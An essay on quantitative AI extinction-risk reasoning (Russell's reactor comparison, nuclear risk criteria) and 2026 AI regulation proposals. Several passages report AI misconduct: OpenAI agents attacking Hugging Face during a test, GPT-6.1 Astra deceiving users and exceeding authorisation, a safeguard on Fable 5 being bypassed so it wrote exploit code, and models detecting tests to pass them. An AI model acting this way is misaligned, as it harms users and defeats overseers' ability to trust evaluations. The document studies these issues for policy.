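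Researchers can test a risk model in some ways without waiting for a disaster. They can change each input to see how much the result moves, test one part of the model separately, or compare several models built on different assumptions. Two models may produce different totals for the annual damage from cyber attacks, but in both, checking customers' identities may prevent more of that damage than a better filter would. A company could reasonably act on that ranking even if it trusted neither total.

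In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI compares its first estimates to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and hopes that disagreements over particular numbers will improve them. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the reactor study was also more useful for finding weaknesses than for its overall figure. But the reactor analysts had failure records for many of the pumps and valves, while SaferAI has to rely on estimates from experts or language models for most of the steps in an attack.

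## Does a tolerable meltdown risk imply a tolerable extinction risk?

It doesn't, because regulators set nuclear safety goals by comparing reactor accidents with the everyday risks of people who live near a plant, and that comparison gives no value for the loss of everyone. Stuart Russell nevertheless starts from the risk of a meltdown when he argues for a limit on the risk of human extinction from AI:

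1. Society accepts a meltdown risk of about one in a million, or one in 10 million, a year.
2. Extinction would be far worse, so the acceptable risk must be lower, at one in 100 million a year or less.
3. Leaders of AI companies put the risk from AI at 10% to 25%.
4. AI is therefore many thousands or millions of times too dangerous.

Several of these figures are doubtful, but the gap is so wide that correcting them doesn't close it. The objection that the percentages in step 3 are only opinions is harder to answer.

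### How Russell's figures vary

Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes Russell as saying that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". His own inputs give a much larger number. The lowest figure for AI in the interview is 10%, from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the highest is 25%, from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell's limit for extinction was between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. The ratio therefore runs from

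0.10 ÷ 1/100,000,000 = 10 million

to

0.25 ÷ 1/1,000,000,000 = 250 million.

Russell's range would be right if he had divided 10% by the two meltdown figures he uses, one in a million and one in 10 million.

He gave other versions within a few months. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Summify's *An AI Expert Warning*, an automatically generated summary, lists the figures he used on the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*. The New World's *Germansplaining* describes a talk in Munich, and Mint covered one in New Delhi.

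| Occasion | Acceptable meltdown risk a year | Acceptable extinction risk a year | Risk from AI | Russell's ratio | Recomputed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony, December 2025 | Not given | 1 in 100 million | 25% | Not given | 25 million |
| Podcast, December 2025 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 25–30% | "Millions" | 25–30 million |
| Interview, December 2025 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 10–25% | 100,000 to 1 million | 10–250 million |
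| Munich, January 2026 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 10% | 10 million | 10 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 1 in 10 million | Not given | 10–20%, or 60–70% according to some engineers | 10 to 50 million | 1–7 million, using the meltdown figure |

The New Delhi ratio makes sense if Russell was comparing a 10–50% risk with his usual limit of one in 100 million. By September 2026, when he spoke to NDTV about putting a barrier in front of AI companies, he no longer gave a number for it.

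### Scaling from a meltdown to extinction

The US benchmark for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the first step uses a figure at least a hundred times too strict for American plants. A bigger problem is how to derive a tolerable extinction risk from any meltdown figure.

The US goal for prompt deaths allows a risk of about 5 in 10 million a year for the average neighbour of a nuclear plant. Suppose a technology exposes every person on Earth to that risk. If people die independently, about 4,000 of the world's 8 billion die each year. If everyone dies together, extinction comes after two million years on average. Each person's annual risk is the same in both cases, so a limit on individual risk allows both. Taken literally, the US goal would permit an extinction risk of one in 2 million a year, 50 times Russell's limit.

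Nuclear engineers have proposed criteria, called frequency-consequence curves, that allow large accidents less often than small ones. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed one that linked the acceptable frequency of an accident to the amount of radioactive iodine it released. General Atomic, a reactor company, later proposed one for property damage, under which an accident that costs ten times as much must be ten times rarer.

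The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards went a little further in its 1980 trial goals. It wanted one accident with many early deaths to count for more than many accidents with one or two deaths each, so it raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths would then count as about 4,000. According to the NRC history of the safety goals, the committee proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths, and a goal of 2, per 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which a large reactor generates in a little over a year. The limit and goal for early deaths were five times stricter, at 2 and 0.4.

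For an accident that kills 8 billion people, the rule gives

8,000,000,000^1.2 ≈ 765 billion equivalent deaths

2 ÷ 765 billion ≈ 1 in 380 billion.

That is the highest probability allowed over roughly one reactor-year. The goal of 0.4 gives about 1 in 1.9 trillion. The Dutch rule on nuclear accidents, which tightens with the square of the death toll, gives a far smaller number:

| Rule | Extinction risk it would allow, per reactor-year or year |
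|---|---|
| US goal for an individual's risk of prompt death | 1 in 2 million |
| Russell's limit | 1 in 100 million |
| 1980 limit without the exponent | 1 in 4 billion |
| 1980 limit with the exponent of 1.2 | 1 in 380 billion |
| Dutch rule | 1 in 64 billion trillion |

Russell's limit is therefore lenient compared with what these rules would produce. Gilman reports that Russell has put Chernobyl's death toll at about 4,000, so extinction would kill two million times as many people. A proportional rule that accepted one extinction every 100 million years would also accept a Chernobyl every 50 years.

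The stricter results don't deserve much trust either. The committee chose its exponent for reactor accidents, and at 8 billion deaths, using 1.1 instead of 1.2 would make the limit about ten times looser. General Atomic's scheme also had a cut-off at a frequency of one in a million. Its engineers did not expect an accident rarer than that to affect the public, because they reasoned that it was 99% certain not to happen during the whole US nuclear programme. Disregarding a 1% chance may be sensible for a local accident, but few people would do so for extinction.

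Physicists have had a similar argument about a particle collider that opened in New York State in 2000. Before it opened, some people feared it might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance was below one in 50 million and found this reassuring. In 2004 Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, this bound still allowed an expected 120 deaths. He calculated that to be consistent with radiation policy, the risk could be no more than about one in 10 billion a year, even if future generations counted for nothing. This is close to the limit the 1980 rule gives without its exponent.

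### The asteroid comparison

Russell can also reach his limit without comparing AI to reactors. In his testimony, he said the risk from AI should be comparable to or lower than "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on".

The result depends on which natural hazards Russell includes. The philosopher Toby Ord told the Clearer Thinking podcast that his best guess for all natural extinction risks together is about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million a year, which is a hundred times Russell's limit. Ord thinks supervolcanoes are the largest known contributor. For asteroids and comets alone, his book *The Precipice* (2020) gives about one in a million per century, or one in 100 million a year, which matches Russell's figure.

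A natural risk doesn't obviously justify adding an artificial one of the same size. People don't choose to live with asteroids, and NASA spends money on finding and deflecting them. Nuclear proposals usually set limits far below the natural background risk. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute suggested a design target of about a hundredth of the smallest risk of death from natural hazards. Applied to Ord's total, that fraction gives a limit of one in 100 million a year, and the NRC's 0.1% gives one in a billion. These are the two ends of the range in Russell's interview, so a fraction of the natural risk seems a better basis for his limit than the meltdown figure, although Ord's total is itself an informed guess.

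### A yearly rate and a lifetime belief

Russell conflates a yearly meltdown frequency for one plant with executives' degrees of belief about extinction from a whole technology, which they often state without giving a time period.

The easiest to correct is time. If someone believes there is a probability P of extinction within T years, and the risk is the same every year, the annual risk is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

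Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a departing Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for a ten-year period. That is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. If the 10% covered a century instead, it would be about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times the limit. These averages may hide a few years of higher risk. In *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), Russell uses the image of Russian roulette, which is a single gamble with a 17% chance of death if one of six chambers is loaded.

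The two risks also differ in scope, because Russell compares one nuclear plant with all of AI. If each of the world's 440 or so reactors had a meltdown risk of one in a million a year, there would be a meltdown somewhere about once in 2,300 years, so the risk from nuclear power as a whole would be hundreds of times the risk from one plant. A regulator would have to decide about one AI model at a time, and couldn't tell from a 25% risk from AI over several decades how much of it comes from the model under review. In the interview with Whitworth, Russell doubted that chatbots would lead to AGI, so in his view much of the danger came from systems that did not yet exist.

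Finally, the leaders' percentages may not refer only to extinction. Whitworth describes them as the probability of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which could include disasters that most people survive. A limit set for extinction is too strict for those disasters.

### Are the beliefs good enough to use?

OpenAI tried to keep Russell's testimony out of court. The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that the company's motion called his views "speculative" and "alarmist". Critics replied that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the same 2023 statement on extinction risk as Russell. Altman's signature makes OpenAI look inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the belief they share is more than speculative. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026) reports that Russell did testify, as Musk's expert witness at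 $5,000 an hour, but that the judge told the lawyers the trial was not about AI's safety risks.

Russell concedes much of the objection. When a lawyer asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, he said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He said he did not know where the economist Daron Acemoglu got his 25%, except that it was Acemoglu's best guess. The engineers' 60% to 70% comes from private conversations, so nobody else can check who they were or what they meant. Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of an advanced system, but there is no accepted method for doing so.

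Others think extinction is much less likely. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer argues that AI could not easily cause it.

Russell's best reply is that the gap survives very large errors. Take the lowest of the leaders' figures, 10%, and make three corrections in the companies' favour:

- Spread it over a century, which gives about 1 in 1,000 a year.
- Assume that only one catastrophe in ten would be an extinction, which gives 1 in 10,000.
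- Assume that the leaders overestimate the danger tenfold, which gives 1 in 100,000.

The result is still 1,000 times Russell's limit of one in a million and ten times Ord's figure for all natural risks. Anyone who accepts the limit and believes that AI meets it would have to be at least 99.9999% sure that AI won't cause extinction this century. Calling the 10% speculative doesn't justify that confidence, because uncertainty about the risk doesn't show that it is below the limit.

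This reply is persuasive up to a point, but it now relies on the developers' inability to rule out the danger rather than on the leaders' percentages. Someone could make the same complaint about any new technology with an imaginable path to extinction. The physicists could answer it for their collider because cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, but AI developers have no comparable natural experiment to cite.

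AI executives' stated estimates of extinction risk still matter. If the head of a reactor company said his new design had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the country, regulators would refuse it without waiting for a fault tree. Some people suspect AI executives of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful. Russell answers, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that Altman was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed. That is evidence that Altman was sincere, though he could still be wrong. But stated beliefs would make a poor licensing test, because a company could improve its result by telling its executives to stop giving estimates.

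### What about the benefits?

Russell says people tolerate reactors partly because the benefit is clear. The 1980 limits also take the benefit into account, because they allow a number of deaths per unit of electricity. The committee compared its figures with the 10 to 200 deaths that pollution from a coal plant would cause while generating the same amount. Russell's limit for AI makes no allowance for benefits.

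Including AI's benefits can change the answer a lot. An extinction risk of 0.1% a year means 8 million expected deaths a year. Cancer kills about 10 million people annually, so an AI that cured all cancer and had no other benefit would still save more lives than the expected deaths from that risk. A person who is very optimistic about medicine and counts only people alive today could therefore accept a risk 100,000 times Russell's limit.

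This calculation is open to strong objections. It gives no weight to future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct. It also ignores that people near a reactor have some say over it through their government, whereas an AI company in California can endanger people in countries that have no influence over the company.

The calculation also assumes that the choice is between dangerous AI and no AI. Russell believes that safe superintelligent AI is possible but that companies are not on the path to it. If he is right, a delay would postpone the cancer cure, not prevent it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who is unsure how worried to be about AI, estimates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. A full percentage point would save 80 million,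 as many as cancer kills in eight years. By that measure, each percentage point removed would justify a delay of up to eight years, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many points a delay would remove.

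## What could AI regulation borrow without a failure-rate number?

Most of the institutions that regulate reactors, aircraft and medicines can operate without a failure rate, so governments could set up versions of them for AI now:

- Approval before use: an airline can't fly a new type of airliner until the FAA has certified its design.
- A burden of proof on the developer: the FDA must refuse a drug if it has too little information to judge its safety.
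- Independent examiners: NRC staff review a reactor designer's risk assessment themselves.
- Safety cases: British inspectors required one for Sizewell B's protection software.
- Incident investigation: the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer.
- Power to withdraw a product: the FAA kept the 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months.

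Even without a failure-rate number, someone has to decide how much safety is enough. The FDA decides this drug by drug, and the NRC relies mostly on detailed requirements for equipment and staff. The main AI proposals of 2026 would create institutions like these, but they include little detail about the standard a model would have to meet.

### Amodei's aviation-style regulator

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a regulator modelled on the FAA. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. His scheme has three steps:

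1. A model comes under the rules if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power. He does not give the amount.
2. A qualified third party tests it for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
3. The government considers the results and can block the release, or reverse it, if the risks are unacceptable.

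The testers could work for a government agency or for private firms that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents. To prevent political favouritism, Amodei would let the government act only on the four listed risks.

Amodei sets no numerical pass mark and does not define "unacceptable". Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy has made him wary of fixed lists of requirements. He warns that rules that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. This is a good reason to let an agency choose the tests, but a law could still set how much risk is tolerable. In aviation, for example, the regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA's guidance covers how to show that they are.

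Anthropic has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, near-term risk" of major harm from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Major harm means damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt.

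These figures define how bad the harm must be, but not how likely. A judge could read "foreseeable" as a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 10,000 chance. The draft bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt the model. An aircraft maker has to persuade the FAA before its aircraft can enter service, so on this point the bill is much weaker than the regime Amodei cites as his template.

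### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a rival plan for a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under federal oversight.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body classify any model that scores high enough on a chosen set of benchmarks as "frontier-class", whatever country it comes from. Companies would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. It might update the tests every quarter. It would consult the companies about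 the tests at first, but later write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train for them.

Under Hassabis's proposal, once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it before release in the US. He doesn't say who would decide that the assessment was good enough, or what score would count as a pass. His benchmarks determine which models need a review, but they don't establish whether a model is safe.

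The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan, according to TechCentral. Critics doubted that companies would police themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that self-regulation "is not viable" and would create conflicts of interest. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecoms regulator, pointed out that international banking standards worked because ignoring them brought real penalties.

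The plan no longer includes a government supervisor. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. White House work on a public-private regulator had stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The new body would support outside testing, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. These are useful jobs, but FINRA can also fine brokers and bar them from the business, and a federal agency oversees it.

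### Safety cases for training

Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal test. Drug law covers the equivalent stage by requiring a company to send the FDA its plans before it tries a new drug on people.

OpenAI proposed a similar check on training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI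 plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

The review process includes several checks that don't require a number. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes them:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
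- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI pauses every affected run.

A safety case applies only "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A training run has a fairly clear context, because the developer controls the computers and can cut them off from the internet, and engineers can test whether an agent gets out. A public chatbot has millions of users with different purposes, so a safety case for its release is much harder to write.

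A safety case also doesn't settle what level of risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so reviewers must decide what is unacceptable. The reviewers with a veto at OpenAI all work for the company, which wants to finish the training run.

Outside examiners could help regulate AI without a failure-rate number. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months checking claims such as "models have not attempted subversion during internal use". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access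 Sam Altman promised in September. The examiners can publish criticism, but they have no equivalent of an FAA official's power to refuse to certify an aircraft.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

The US had no federal law requiring approval of frontier models. President Trump's order of 2 June asked agencies to set up a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly rules out using it for mandatory licensing. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require developers to disclose safety information, but not to get approval for their models.

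The government has nevertheless shown that it can withdraw a model. It used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, after Amazon researchers got around one of the model's safeguards by asking it to read code and fix the flaws. According to TechCentral, the model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable rivals could do the same, and complained that the negotiations to restore access had no rules or protocol. A regulator with published criteria might still have suspended Fable 5, but Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

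Several bills would go further:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | The government | "Unacceptable" risk in four areas |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A stated severity of harm, with no stated probability |
| Hassabis's plan, once mandatory | Not specified | Failing an assessment, with no stated score |
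| American AI Security Act | The government, after a review by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A decision by the department after a reported incident |

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November. The bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Congress removed a similar default-approval rule from drug law in 1962.

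The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but might not have covered the attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Frontier safety rules have supporters in both parties, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

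The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents. It does not require approval before release, although the European Commission can make a company restrict or withdraw a model.

China has the closest thing to premarket approval. Since 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering most chatbots to the public. Under technical guidance from 2024, at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. But much of the test concerns political and social content, and it could not detect a disaster that happens once in a million conversations.

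### Does drug approval suit AI?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined the question with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of minimum experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. A licence alone isn't enough, because the regulator needs evidence to judge. They think a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

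- It is hard to say what the product is. A pill has a fixed formula, while companies update AI models and connect them to new tools.
- Nobody knows the range of possible harms well enough to give them probabilities.
- The harm can spread to people who never used the product.
- Several companies may share responsibility, since one trains the model, another adapts it and a third sells the result.

These problems affect more than numerical limits. If a hospital's supplier adapts an approved model, for example, the regulator has to decide whether the adapted model is a new product. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests, which could make approval more workable later.

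The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was more optimistic in *Safe before sale* (2023). It compared large AI models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, which includes pacemakers, and found the models at least as complex and more novel. It recommended checks throughout a model's development and use, with regulators examining the evidence directly. Repeated checks would help with products that keep changing, but the regulator would need far more staff than one that inspects each model once. *Certified Safe* (2024) also supports approval regulation, but recommends that governments prepare before applying it to frontier models.

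In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the FDA is valuable as much for the information it makes companies produce as for the dangerous products it blocks. If this is right, a regulator could be useful before it knows how to set a limit on harm.

### Delay, large firms and dependent regulators

The most serious objection to approval is that people may die while they wait. The economist Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs in the US fell by more than half after the 1962 law. Britain saw a decline too, so some of the US decline had other causes, but later research found that the US decline was steeper.

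A 30-day review is much shorter than drug development, but people could still die because of the delay. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 12,000 lives a year. Delaying it by 30 days would lead to about 1,000 deaths. The review would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the probability of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than 0.1 percentage points. The delay would usually lead to fewer than 1,000 deaths, because doctors could keep using the previous model. A regulator could also let hospitals use a promising model early under supervision.

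Frequent releases make even a short review difficult. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, so the NSA could still have been reviewing GPT-6 Astra when the next model was ready. A regulator could save time by fully reviewing only major changes. But Boeing's expansion of MCAS on the 737 MAX looked like a modest change to an existing aircraft, so somebody independent should decide what counts as major.

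Slower releases may also be a benefit. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that the release cycle has become too fast. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He also thinks new rules alone won't fix the problem.

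Regulation can favour large firms because they can spread its costs over more sales. Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1990 that FDA rules had badly hurt research at small American drug companies, while large ones gained from weaker competition. The AI proposals try to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it builds very large models and has either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. This protects start-ups, but a company just below the thresholds could release a dangerous model without review. Hassabis would base coverage on a model's capability instead, which targets the danger better but could burden a small developer that builds a very capable model cheaply.

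The regulator may also depend on the companies it regulates. FAA officials did not understand the expanded MCAS partly because Boeing had not properly told them about it. Industry insiders cited in ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) say the US government's AI testing centre lacks the expertise and money to examine frontier models adequately. Those insiders have an interest in the industry having its own safety body, but AI companies do pay far more than governments.

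Compulsory fees could pay for better regulatory staff. Drug and device companies supply nearly half of the FDA's budget, which critics say pressures it to work quickly. But a company can't take its fee to a more lenient agency for US approval, whereas an AI developer that chooses its own auditors can replace them.

### Does approval help before anyone agrees on a measure?

American drug law suggests that regulators can require evidence before settling the detailed standard for judging it. In 1962 Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of whether a drug worked, but left the details to others. The FDA published detailed criteria only in 1970, and regulators worked out much of the standard while applying it.

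The FDA also had to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when companies did not have to show that their drugs worked. It asked the National Academy of Sciences for help in 1966. Of the 3,443 products in the review, the FDA had found 1,051, or about 30%, ineffective by 1984. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years. Before 1962, companies had little reason to pay for a trial that might ruin a profitable product, and a company that ran one risked losing sales to a competitor that didn't.

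An approval rule could change AI companies' incentives in the same way, particularly for failures they can count. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived users and exceeded their authorisation more often than its predecessor did. OpenAI could make this decision by comparing the two models, without setting an acceptable rate of deception. A regulator could require similar comparisons and have outsiders repeat them. But a more capable model may do more damage even if it fails no more often, and the older model may itself have been unsafe.

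The drug precedent applies less well to catastrophic risks from AI. In 1962, researchers already knew how to run controlled trials and could often see within months whether patients got better. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model will cause a disaster. Even for drugs, the trials required for approval gave much better evidence about benefits than about rare harms, as the Vioxx case showed.

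Companies may also learn to pass the test without making the product safer. A commenter on Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* gives the example of Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. The cars met the legal limit in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Volkswagen deceived regulators for years, even though they had an exact limit and a reliable way to measure emissions. Researchers exposed the deception by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

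An AI model may detect that it is being tested, even if nobody programmed it to. An approval regime would therefore need examiners who can invent new tests, inspect training records and check what happens after release. The regulator should also publish its predictions about each model it approves and compare them with later incidents. If most serious incidents were of kinds the tests had missed, companies would be producing a lot of evidence without providing what the regulator needed.
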